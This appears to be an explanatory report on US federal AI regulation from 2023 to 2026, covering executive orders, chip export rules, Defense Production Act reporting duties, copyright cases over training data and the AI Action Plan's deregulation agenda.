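# Has US federal policy removed regulatory barriers to training and deploying AI models?

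## Who makes the rules for AI in the United States, and what does it take to remove one?

Congress, the president, federal agencies and the states all make rules that affect artificial intelligence (AI) in the United States, and no single law covers the field. Since January 2025, President Donald Trump's administration has argued that regulation holds back American AI and that it is removing the obstacles. In the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), signed on June 2, 2026, Trump credited his administration with "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" that President Joe Biden's had placed on AI developers and researchers. Judging that claim requires knowing which kinds of rules a president can end with a signature and which are beyond his power to change.

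Congress has never passed a general AI statute. Members have introduced hundreds of bills that mention AI since 2017, but fewer than 30 had become law by May 2025, according to *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey by Congress's nonpartisan Congressional Research Service. Nearly half of those were provisions inside spending or defense bills. The broadest, the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, created a coordinating office and an advisory committee and directed money to research, but it gave no agency general power over how companies build or use AI.

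A company also doesn't need a federal license to train a model. Executive Order 14409 lets developers volunteer models with advanced cyber capabilities for government testing before release, but the section on this testing gives agencies no authority to require a license or preclearance. The administration had considered licensing the most powerful models, a "brief flirtation" according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS. The federal government can still restrict models in other ways. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the administration required Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, to suspend access to one of its frontier models.

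Most of the law that binds AI companies is state law or federal law that wasn't written for AI. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026), which compares eight jurisdictions, notes that US federal agencies apply powers they already had and that states supply many of the binding rules for particular uses. A hospital that uses AI to read scans answers to health regulators, and a bank that uses it to score loans must follow lending law. Both are also subject to the general law of fraud, discrimination, contract and copyright, which applies whether or not a computer made the decision.

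The rules a company faces also depend on what it does with AI. A developer trains models and has few federal duties specific to that work, but a growing number of state ones. A deployer uses a model in a product, a service or a decision about someone, and is subject to its industry's regulator. A compute buyer buys or rents chips and data center capacity, so it has to deal with export licensing, building permits and the electricity grid. Google is all three. A small clinic that uses a transcription tool is only a deployer, so ending a chip rule does not change the rules it faces.

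### The kinds of rule

A statute is an act of Congress. It can bind private parties directly or give an agency the power to bind them. For example, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a license to export listed technology, and the list includes advanced AI chips.

Agencies use such powers to write regulations, which have the force of law. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency normally publishes a proposal, takes public comments, answers the significant ones and then issues a final rule, a process called notice and comment. The health department followed it for its 2024 rule, which required makers to disclose how the predictive tools in certified health-record software work. Agencies can issue some regulations faster as interim final rules, which take effect before the agency collects comments. Commerce did this in January 2025 with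 the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licenses to export advanced chips and the weights (the trained numerical parameters) of the most advanced models.

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to federal agencies. Orders usually affect private people "only indirectly," according to a 1957 congressional description that the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders* still relies on. But an order that rests on a statute or the Constitution can have the force of law. When Trump's supporters speak of Biden-era regulation, they most often mean Executive Order 14110, Biden's October 2023 order on AI safety.

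Agencies issue guidance to explain how they read the law or plan to enforce it. Guidance generally lacks the force of law, but a company that ignores it can still face legal consequences. In May 2025, the Commerce Department published guidance on the use of American chips to train Chinese AI models. *US Export Controls on "AI Diffusion" Officially Paused* (2025), a client note from the law firm WilmerHale, explains that the law treats exporters who have read such a warning as knowing about the risk, and that this knowledge can trigger a license requirement for goods that would otherwise need none.

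An enforcement settlement binds only the company that signs it, but other companies read it for hints about what an agency will tolerate, so one settlement can change behavior across an industry. The Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, reached a settlement in 2024 with Rytr, whose AI tool could write product reviews for people who had never used the product. The commission can reopen its own orders, and it set aside the Rytr order in December 2025.

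A state law applies to anyone within the state's jurisdiction, which can include almost everyone who sells software online. California's A.B. 2013, for example, requires developers to disclose information about the data they used to train generative AI.

### How a barrier comes down

A president can revoke an executive order in a day, and the next president can restore it just as quickly. Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, hours after taking office. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* traces an order about union notices that George H. W. Bush issued in 1992, Bill Clinton reversed in 1993, George W. Bush restored in 2001 and Barack Obama reversed again in 2009. Revoking an order does not undo what agencies have already done under it. The Council on Foreign Relations judged in *What to Know About the New Trump Administration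 Executive Order* that ending Executive Order 14110 had "little substantive impact" because agencies had essentially finished the tasks in it.

Guidance is almost as easy to withdraw. An agency can rescind it without taking public comments unless a particular statute requires more, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Transitions* (2024). A later administration can reinstate it the same way.

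Repealing a regulation is slow because an agency must generally follow the procedure it would use to make a new rule. *A Step-by-Step Guide to Agency Rulemaking and Rule Rollbacks* (EELP, 2025), from Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program, gives the time for each stage. A White House office reviews a significant proposal, normally within 90 days. The public then has 30 to 90 days to comment. The same office reviews the final version for up to 90 more days, and the rule usually takes effect at least 30 days after publication. Two 90-day reviews, a 90-day comment period and a 30-day wait add up to 300 days, not including the time to draft the proposal or answer the comments. Axios (2017), covering the environmental rollbacks of Trump's first term, reported that repealing most rules would take a year or longer. Opponents can then sue, and a later administration can restore the rule only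 by going through the same process.

An agency can skip notice and comment for "good cause," which courts treat as a standard for emergencies, and rules on military or foreign affairs are exempt. Hart-Curran and Kranz (2026), in *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration*, argue that the administration has stretched these exceptions to deregulate quickly. They cite a count by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, which found that agencies skipped the procedure for about 31% of the final rules they issued between January 20 and July 31, 2025. Skipping it carries legal risk. In 2026 a federal court in Washington struck down much of an immigration appeals rule that the Justice Department had issued this way, and the government appealed. But a rule that takes effect immediately can change what companies do long before a court reviews it.

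Congress can remove a recent rule faster than an agency can. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, both houses can disapprove the rule by a resolution that avoids the Senate filibuster. Once the president signs the resolution, the agency may not issue a substantially similar rule unless a new statute authorizes it, which makes this kind of repeal the hardest to undo. Ballotpedia's *Congressional Review Act* counted 42 rules repealed this way by December 2025, 38 of them under Trump.

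A waiver excuses one applicant from a rule, usually for a fixed term, and leaves the rule in place. The agency needs legal authority to grant waivers and has to review each request, so getting one can take a while. Nuro, a maker of driverless delivery vehicles, asked the federal auto safety regulator in October 2018 to excuse it from standards for equipment such as mirrors and windshields, which make little sense in a vehicle with nobody inside, and got a two-year exemption in February 2020. The agency can decline to renew a waiver, and competitors have to apply for their own.

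An agency can also stop enforcing a rule almost immediately. Commerce did this with the AI Diffusion Rule on May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it. Commerce called this a "rescission" in its announcement, but a year later the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, concluded in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) that Commerce had only announced a plan to rescind the rule, which remained legally in effect. GAO also found that the non-enforcement policy was itself a rule, which Commerce should have sent to Congress before it took effect.

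Declining to enforce a rule protects companies less than repealing it, because a later official can resume enforcement at will. Pillsbury, a law firm, advised exporters in 2026 to keep checking their transactions against the AI Diffusion Rule, even though the administration had called the rule "ill-conceived." The government has five years to bring a case under the export control statute, which is longer than a presidential term, so a later administration could still bring one.

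State laws are the hardest rules for a president to remove, because displacing one (preemption) generally takes an act of Congress or a regulation that Congress authorized. Trump's order of December 11, 2025 against state AI laws therefore works indirectly. AI Law Wiki's *United States Federal Authorities* lists three methods, which are a Justice Department task force to challenge the laws in court, a Commerce Department review of them, and conditions on broadband grants. The White House followed with a legislative framework on March 20, 2026, but it contains recommendations to Congress and is not law, according to the trade site Tech Jacks Solutions.

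Congress has no deadline for acting on them. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft that would preempt state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A Senate draft in September would also override state AI laws, but it would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). If Congress passed the Senate draft, developers would be freed from a set of state rules but subject to a federal power over releases that no general statute provides today. Only Congress or the courts could remove that power.

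### Four checks on a claim of removal

An announcement that Washington has removed a barrier can be true in one sense and false in another. Four questions pull the senses apart:

1. Did a binding rule on private parties exist? Ending a voluntary framework frees nobody from a duty.
2. Did federal policy name it? A rule that no order, plan or agency announcement identified may have ended for unrelated reasons.
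3. Did it legally end? A press release or a promise of future rulemaking is not enough.
4. Did practice change? Companies should be doing something they could not do before, or have stopped doing something they had to.

For the AI Diffusion Rule, the answers in practice and in law came eighteen months apart. The rule bound exporters, Commerce named it, and in May 2025 its new duties ended in practice, but the rule remained in law. *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), a post on Chemical Facility Security News, a blog that follows the review docket, reports that Commerce sent a replacement to the White House for review on February 26, 2026 and had withdrawn it by March 13. The Export Control Reform Act exempts export rules from notice and comment, so slow procedure does not explain the delay. Commerce could have repealed the rule as soon as it decided what would replace it.

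The Commerce Department finally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule on November 19, 2026, through an interim final rule that Gayed (2026) identified as the formal rescission in an investor newsletter, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*. The department's press release (BIS, 2026) covered only new controls on remote access to AI chips and did not mention the repeal. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), the rule restored the license requirements that came before the AI Diffusion Rule and added new ones for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for buyers headquartered in the United States. A Malaysian cloud company that orders advanced American chips therefore gained little from the repeal.

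### Federal actions, October 2023 to December 2026

- October 30, 2023: Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on AI safety.
- January 15, 2025: Commerce publishes the AI Diffusion Rule.
- January 20, 2025: Trump revokes Executive Order 14110.
- January 23, 2025: Trump signs Executive Order 14179, on "removing barriers" to American AI leadership.
- May 13, 2025: Commerce announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
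- July 23, 2025: The White House publishes its AI Action Plan, a list of more than 90 actions.
- December 11, 2025: Trump signs an executive order against state AI laws.
- March 20, 2026: The White House recommends a national AI framework to Congress.
- June 2, 2026: Trump signs Executive Order 14409, on voluntary testing of frontier models.
- November 19, 2026: Commerce's new chip export rule takes effect and ends the AI Diffusion Rule.

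## Which federal laws govern training a model, and what changed after January 2025?

In December 2024, only one federal duty applied specifically to training an AI model. Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to make developers of the largest models report on their work, and Commerce estimated that the requirement covered no more than 15 companies. Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. The general laws that also apply to training, chiefly copyright, did not change, and copyright law has since cost one developer $1.5 billion.

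### What Executive Order 14110 required

Biden based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act of 1950, a Korean War statute that gives the president powers over industry for national defense. Section 4.2 of his executive order, in the Federal Register (2023), gave Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, a "dual-use foundation model." The order defined this as a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that could perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples included helping non-experts make biological weapons and finding software flaws for cyberattacks.

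A developer can't be sure what a model will be able to do before training it. The order therefore set numerical thresholds, which applied until Commerce defined its own:

- Models: more than 10^26 operations of training compute.
- Biological models: more than 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA.
- Computing clusters: a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second, in machines at a single data center with network links faster than 100 gigabits per second.

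Models of DNA and proteins take far less compute to train than chatbots do, so a single threshold would have missed them.

The developer of a model above the thresholds had to tell Commerce about current and planned training and how it protected that training from sophisticated attackers. It also had to report who held the model's weights and how it secured them. It had to submit the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behavior, and describe what it had done in response. The subjects of interest listed in the order included biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and a model's ability to copy itself. Owners of large clusters had to report each cluster's location and total computing power.

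The duty first applied to companies on January 26, 2024, when Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a mandatory survey to those it had identified as developing or planning such models. BIS acted under section 705 of the Act, which lets the president demand information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" and makes willful refusal a crime. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024), a study from the Institute for Law & AI, found that Commerce had published no details of the requirements as of July 2024.

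The order called for information "on an ongoing basis," which a single survey could not provide. On September 11, 2024, Commerce proposed a rule requiring regular reports (Federal Register, 2024). Each quarter, a company would have had to notify BIS of any training run above 10^26 operations, or any new large cluster, under way or planned for the next six months. BIS would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer them, 14 days to fix an incomplete filing and seven days to answer follow-ups. A company with nothing new to report would have had to confirm that for seven quarters in a row before it could stop filing.

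The proposal also changed the definition of a large cluster. It raised the network speed threshold to 300 gigabits per second but dropped the condition that the machines sit in one data center, so it could have covered a cluster spread over several sites. A separate survey would have covered biological models.

Commerce never finalized the rule. The docket entry for the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) lists only a proposed rule, with a comment period that closed on October 11, 2024. So in December 2024, developers had to answer Commerce's survey if they had received it, and could expect to file quarterly reports later.

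### The fight over the Defense Production Act

Opponents argued that Biden had no power to impose the reporting duty. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, made this case to a House subcommittee in March 2024 in *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (Chilson, 2024). He argued that Congress wrote the Defense Production Act to increase defense production. Presidents normally use it to give government contracts priority or to pay for new factories. Chilson thought that demanding confidential documents from companies that might have no government contract would instead discourage production. He also argued that the Constitution leaves lawmaking to Congress, which had 78 AI bills before it at the time. Finally, he argued that the Act is an emergency power and that there was no emergency to justify using it.

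According to the U.S. House hearing record, the subcommittee's chairwoman, Nancy Mace, called the reporting regime "executive overreach and, quite frankly, illegal" and cited a letter from 20 state attorneys general who agreed. In October 2024, the Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a free-market group, asked Commerce to withdraw the proposed rule, warning that it could stifle innovation and threaten proprietary information.

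Bullock and colleagues counter the emergency argument by pointing out that section 705 lets the president collect whatever information he finds necessary or appropriate to administer the Act, and does not mention an emergency. They also argue that safety reports are related to production because manufacturers test their products as part of making them. BIS's 2018 survey of the C-17 military aircraft's supply chain included more than ten pages on physical security and cybersecurity spending. In its proposed rule, Commerce similarly argued that military suppliers were already building AI into aircraft and signals equipment, so the government needed to know which models existed and whether it could rely on them.

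According to Lawfare, a national security law publication, Biden relied on Title VII of the Act, which covers gathering information, and not on Title I, which contains the Act's main power to compel companies.

Chilson's objection to reports with no end date was stronger, because earlier section 705 surveys covered an industry at a single point in time. Bullock and colleagues concede that open-ended reporting in peacetime was unusual and raised real concerns about executive overreach. They cite President George H. W. Bush, who said in 1992 that collecting industrial data this way in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately" on Americans who own and work in businesses. The one-time survey of January 2024 was much like earlier ones, so the proposed quarterly rule was more likely to be challenged in court. Nobody had sued by July 2024, and Trump revoked the order before any court ruled on the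 question.

### What the revocation ended

Section 2(ggg) of Executive Order 14148 revoked the Biden order, according to the notes to the US Code on Counsel Stack, a legal research site. The revocation removed both the instruction to Commerce and the thresholds. Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, published in the Federal Register (2025), which directed his advisers to review every action agencies had taken under the Biden order, including the survey and the proposed rule.

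The revocation left section 705 of the Defense Production Act in place. Congress later extended the Act to September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*. Whenever the Act is in force, a president can order a new survey of AI developers without asking Congress.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer has 25,000 chips that each sustain 4×10^14 operations per second, for a total of 10^19 per second. A training run on these chips would reach the threshold of 10^26 operations in 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. If the developer trained on DNA sequences instead, the run would pass the biological threshold of 10^23 operations in 10^4 seconds, or less than three hours.

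The cluster would not have needed its own report. The order measured clusters by their theoretical peak speed, which is several times what chips sustain in training because they spend much of their time moving data. Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order* gives a peak of 1,979 trillion operations per second for one Nvidia H100, the chip that most large developers were buying in 2023. A cluster of 25,000 H100s would therefore peak at about 5×10^19 operations per second, half the order's reporting threshold for clusters.

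If the run had begun on October 1, 2024, it would have passed 10^26 operations on January 24, 2025, four days after the revocation. The developer would still have been subject to section 4.2 from the start, because the order covered planned training as well as finished models.

| | December 2024 | After January 20, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Report on the training run | Answer to Commerce's mandatory survey, if Commerce sent one | None |
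| Quarterly reports | Proposed, not in force | None |
| Report on the cluster | None, because its peak was below 10^20 | None |
| Red-team results | Due with the survey | None |
| License or approval to train | Never required | Never required |
| Passing a government safety test | Never required | Not required by the revocation or by any statute on training |

State reporting laws and the federal model reviews of 2026 have since added duties from other directions.

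Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that Congress would have to pass new legislation before an agency could require approval of models. They rely partly on the major questions doctrine, under which courts refuse to find sweeping new powers in vague statutes. Some developers voluntarily gave the government early access to models. MeriTalk, a news site on federal technology, reported that the US AI Safety Institute, a Commerce Department office, had signed research and testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

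### Did the Biden order impose onerous control?

The White House published *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership*, a fact sheet for Executive Order 14179, on January 23, 2025. It claimed that the Biden order imposed "onerous and unnecessary government control over the development of AI" and set burdensome requirements for companies. The fact sheet names no model or project that the Biden order stopped or delayed.

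Commerce's figures suggest that its proposed quarterly rule would have been a small burden. It estimated that the rule would take 5,000 hours a year across all the companies it covered. If there were 15 of them, each would spend about 333 hours, or roughly eight weeks of one employee's time, which would cost about $67,000 at $200 an hour. The training run in the example uses about 69 million chip-hours, which would cost around $139 million at an illustrative price of $2 each. Even if Commerce's estimate was ten times too low, the paperwork would have cost about half of one percent as much as the run. The rule never took effect, so the actual burden was one survey.

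Besides the hours spent filling in a form, companies risked a leak of their security measures or training plans, which could do far more damage. But the Act prohibits the government from publishing such information unless the president finds that withholding it would harm national defense.

A better argument for the White House is that the order would have led to more rules. Chilson counted 136 tasks for federal agencies in it, including 32 guidance documents and 11 proposed regulations. He warned that companies could not safely ignore the guidance, because the FTC uses published best practices to judge whether a company has acted unfairly, and courts could adopt federal testing standards in negligence cases. Commerce also expected more companies to exceed the reporting thresholds over time. These fears are reasonable for deployers in regulated industries as well as developers, but they concern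 rules that might have come, while the fact sheet claimed that the order already imposed control.

Most of the order did not regulate companies. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, classes *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* as applying mainly to the government, and a large part of the order dealt with agencies' own use of AI. On training, companies had to tell Commerce about a model but remained free to build it, so "control" is the wrong word. The White House has nonetheless repeated the claim. *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) credits Trump with ending "overreaching and harmful AI policies," though for developers he ended a survey and a proposal for more reports.

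### Copyright and training data

Copyright is a much bigger legal risk for developers than the reporting duty was. To train a language model, a developer copies and stores enormous amounts of text. The Copyright Act gives authors the exclusive right to copy their work, so copying it without a license is infringement unless an exception applies.

The exception that developers rely on is fair use. A court weighs four factors:

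1. The purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial and whether it is "transformative," meaning that it serves a new purpose.
2. The nature of the original work. Fiction gets more protection than factual writing.
3. How much of the work the user copied.
4. The effect on the market for the work.

No agency can approve a use in advance, so a developer finds out whether its training was lawful when someone sues. An owner of a registered work can usually choose statutory damages of at least $750 per work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful. For 500,000 books, that is a range of $375 million to $75 billion.

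Courts disagree most about the first and fourth fair use factors. Developers argue that training is transformative because a model learns patterns from books and does not republish them. Authors reply that companies could pay for licenses, and that a model can flood the market with competing books even if none of them copies a sentence, a harm lawyers call market dilution.

Two federal judges in San Francisco ruled on whether training is fair use in the same week of June 2025. In Bartz v. Anthropic, Judge William Alsup held that training Claude on books was fair use, and so was buying printed books and scanning them. But Anthropic had also downloaded more than seven million pirated books to build a permanent library, and he held that fair use did not cover that (Techdirt, *Judge Alsup*, 2025). Anthropic faced a class action trial over the pirated library and settled for $1.5 billion, or about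 $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) reports that the settlement won approval in July 2026.

In the other case, Kadrey v. Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta against 13 authors. He found Meta's training highly transformative, but he thought market dilution could defeat fair use in many cases. He thought these authors had lost because they offered almost no evidence of it. Both rulings depended on the facts before each judge, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records*. The US Copyright Office had similarly reported in May 2025 that some training would qualify as fair use and some would not.

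The first appeals court to rule on AI training and fair use decided against the developer, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. ROSS Intelligence had built a legal search engine to compete with Thomson Reuters' Westlaw. Contractors wrote about 25,000 training memos for it, each pairing a legal question with passages from court opinions. They drew many of the questions from Westlaw's headnotes, the short summaries that its editors write. On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit upheld a ruling that ROSS had infringed copyright in 2,243 headnotes. In the court's opinion, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case." She wrote that ROSS had used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose and meant to compete directly with their owner.

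The scope of the decision is disputed. Mills reports it as a general holding that training is not fair use wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging, but the holding in the opinion is narrower and rests on ROSS's purpose and its competition with Westlaw. ROSS's system also wasn't generative AI. It returned passages from existing court opinions, so a developer whose model writes new text can argue that its purpose is further from the original's. Writing for a group of copyright owners, Madigan (2026) thinks the court's reasoning threatens those developers too, in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Authors Alliance, a nonprofit that favors wide access to written work, objects to an earlier step in the decision. Its *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the judges misapplied merger, the doctrine that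 nobody can own a phrase when there are only a few ways to express the idea.

The decision binds federal trial courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, but not those in New York or California, where the most important cases against AI companies are pending. The largest is a group of suits against OpenAI before Judge Sidney Stein in New York. According to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026), both sides have asked him, or expect him, to decide fair use without a trial, and the question was still open as of November 5, 2026.

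The arguments before Judge Stein rely on older cases. An appeals court whose rulings bind him held in 2015 that Google could scan millions of books to make them searchable. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, told him in an October brief that the Google case was different and that the Supreme Court's 2023 decision against the Andy Warhol Foundation had weakened such precedents. In the Warhol case, the Supreme Court held that licensing his portrait of Prince to a magazine served much the same purpose as the photograph he had worked from. The Copyright Alliance also argues that companies already sell licenses for AI training, and that using pirated copies should count heavily against a developer. *AI and Copyrights* (2026), from the technology industry association CCIA, defends training as fair use and calls the OpenAI litigation the most important chance yet to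 settle the issue.

### What the White House has proposed on copyright

In a July 2025 speech launching his AI Action Plan, Trump said that AI companies should be free to use copyrighted works, but the plan itself proposed no change to copyright law. In the legislative framework it sent to Congress in March 2026, the White House said it believed that training does not infringe copyright, but recommended leaving the question to the courts.

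On September 1, 2026, the Justice Department told Judge Stein the same thing in a statement of interest, a filing that gives the government's view of a case between other parties. It argued that requiring paid licenses would put American AI companies at a "competitive disadvantage" (Albanese, 2026, *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief*). It also called market dilution a "deeply flawed" theory because, under it, developers are blamed for works that infringe nobody's copyright (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026, *United States files Statement of Interest in OpenAI lawsuits*).

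In *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight*, Sag (2026), a law professor, thinks the Justice Department mostly got the law right. He notes that its filing separated training from a model's outputs, so a developer could still be liable if its model reproduced a protected book. *Scoop* (Fischer and Flynn, 2026) reports that the filing surprised key federal agencies, which suggests that the administration had not settled its position internally before the department filed.

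A statement of interest is only an argument, which Judge Stein can reject. Four weeks after the filing, the Third Circuit ruled against a developer. Only Congress can amend the Copyright Act, and the White House has not asked it to exempt training. Copyright law therefore still constrains training, although the administration has identified this as a problem. Developers can reduce the risk by paying for licenses or, under Judge Alsup's reasoning, by buying a copy of each book.

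### Privacy and access to data

The United States has no general federal privacy law, so the limits on training with personal data depend on where the data came from. Health privacy rules restrict what hospitals can share with a developer, and online services need a parent's consent to collect data from children under 13. The FTC can also act against any company that obtains data deceptively. In 2021 it made Everalbum, a photo storage company, delete facial recognition models built with users' photos. Bullock and colleagues say the FTC's existing powers could help the government monitor training, but they doubt the commission would use them to license training.

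Other laws cover how developers collect data from websites. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits unauthorized access to computers. In 2022 a federal appeals court found that the act probably does not stop companies from scraping public pages, but a site can still sue a scraper for breaking its terms of service. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits bypassing technical barriers that protect copyrighted works. Canadian news publishers included a claim under that law in an October 2026 suit against Anthropic, according to Mills. If courts accept such claims, a developer could win on fair use and still owe damages for how it got the articles.

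## Which rules did the executive orders and the AI Action Plan name?

Trump set out his policy of removing barriers to AI in two executive orders in January 2025 and in the AI Action Plan that July. The only documents he named there as obstacles were Biden's Executive Order 14110 and two White House memos on how federal agencies use and buy AI, none of which was a regulation. The two orders and the plan's section on red tape don't mention copyright or chip export licensing. The administration left agencies to find other barriers, and in September 2025 it asked the public to help.

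### Executive Order 14179

Trump signed this order on January 23, 2025, three days after he revoked Biden's. The White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025) says in its opening section that it "revokes certain existing AI policies and directives that act as barriers," but no later section revokes anything. Those sections call for an action plan within 180 days, a review of what agencies had done under the Biden order, and changes to the two memos.

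Trump told his advisers on science, on national security, and on AI and crypto to review "all policies, directives, regulations, orders, and other actions taken pursuant to" Executive Order 14110. Where they found an obstacle, the head of the responsible agency had to "suspend, revise, or rescind" it, or propose doing so. An agency that couldn't finish immediately had to grant whatever exemptions the law allowed in the meantime.

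The review covered actions that agencies had taken under Biden's order, regardless of their effect. It included even harmless reports, but it excluded a regulation that kept an AI product off the market if the agency had written it under an older statute. Most of the rules that bind hospitals and banks come from older statutes. Because most of Biden's order concerned the government's own work, the review was unlikely to find many duties on private companies beyond Commerce's survey and its proposed quarterly reports.

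The review still had a legal purpose. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* notes that revoking Biden's order had left agencies' earlier actions in place. But Trump did not require his advisers to publish what they found.

### The two memos on the government's own AI

The memos, M-24-10 and M-24-18, came from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies spend and operate. M-24-10 covered agencies' use of AI, and M-24-18 covered their purchases of it. Trump gave OMB 60 days to revise them. The replacements, M-25-21 and M-25-22, are dated April 3, 2025, ten days after the deadline.

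In M-25-21, OMB told the heads of executive departments and agencies, whom the Biden memo also addressed, to promote innovation and adopt AI faster, but it kept much of the old system. Agencies must still have chief AI officers and governance boards, publish inventories of their AI systems, and follow minimum practices for managing risk, according to *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*, a legal commentary on JD Supra. FedScoop, a news site on government technology, also reported that the new memos kept some of the same structures.

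The risk practices apply to "high-impact" AI, which includes systems that affect health, safety, critical infrastructure, or a person's access to housing, credit or a job. *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, notes that both administrations listed uses they presumed to be risky but let each agency make the final decision. An agency that wants software to screen benefit applications therefore goes through much the same steps as before.

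The new memos are stricter in one respect. M-25-22 explicitly bars companies from training their AI systems on nonpublic government data without the agency's consent, while earlier policy was less formal on this point. According to JD Supra, AI-specific instructions will bind contractors only after the government amends the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for federal contracts.

OMB formally rescinded both Biden memos, but they were instructions to federal agencies and imposed no duties on companies that never sold to the government. Companies that do sell to it may gain if agencies buy faster, though that would come from agencies being more willing to buy rather than from a lighter rule.

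### The Action Plan's five recommendations on red tape

The White House published the AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025. In the plan's chapter on red tape (AGORA, *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025), the White House credits Trump with rescinding a Biden order that "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime." This is a weaker and more accurate claim than the one in the January fact sheet, that the Biden order was already imposing onerous control.

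The chapter makes five recommendations:

- The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) should ask businesses and the public which federal regulations hinder AI, then work with agencies on a response.
- OMB should work with all agencies to identify, revise or repeal regulations, guidance and other documents that unnecessarily hinder AI.
- OMB should work with agencies that fund AI projects to take account of a state's AI rules when they award money.
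- The Federal Communications Commission should examine whether state AI rules interfere with its work.
- The administration should review the Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) investigations from the Biden years, along with its final orders and consent decrees, and seek to change or set aside any that unduly burden AI.

The recommendations on funding and on the Federal Communications Commission target states, whose laws the president can't repeal. The OSTP and OMB recommendations concern federal rules but don't name any.

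The FTC recommendation is the most concrete of the five. It refers to a known set of binding orders against particular companies, though it names no case. Five months later the FTC set aside one of these orders, releasing the review-writing company Rytr but no other company.

In other chapters, the White House asked the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. It also recommended that the government buy large language models only from developers who ensure that their systems are free of "top-down ideological bias."

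The plan also attributes established industries' slow adoption of AI to distrust of the technology and complex regulation, but also to "a lack of clear governance and risk mitigation standards." Solving that last problem, in a hospital for example, requires someone to write standards.

The plan has no legal force of its own. In *The AI Action Plan* (2025), the American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, welcomes the plan as a first step but argues that its recommendations will be unenforceable unless Congress acts. That is right about statutes and state laws, but agencies can repeal federal regulations under powers they already have.

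### What OSTP asked the public

OSTP published its *Notice of Request for Information; Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* on September 26, 2025, and gave the public until October 27 to respond. In the notice, OSTP argued that most federal rules predate modern AI and assume that a human does the work. For example, some rules require that a person be able to explain each decision, and others require a product to be approved only once, on the assumption that it won't change. OSTP said medical device rules fit poorly with diagnostic software that updates continuously, and it also pointed to vehicle safety standards that assume a driver.

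It sorted the barriers into five categories:

1. **Regulatory mismatch.** A rule makes assumptions about human work that don't suit AI, such as a requirement for constant human supervision. The agency can often still achieve the rule's purpose by granting waivers or running pilot programs.
2. **Structural incompatibility.** The law leaves no room for the AI application at all, for instance because a statute requires a human decision-maker. Congress may have to change it, or the agency may have to rewrite the regulation.
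3. **Lack of regulatory clarity.** Existing law plausibly covers the AI system, but no agency has explained how. The remedy is guidance or a technical standard.
4. **Direct hindrance.** The regulation targets AI itself and holds it back.
5. **Organizational factors.** An agency's staff may not know about the flexibility they already have, or may lack the skills to use it. OSTP conceded that these are not barriers in the rules themselves.

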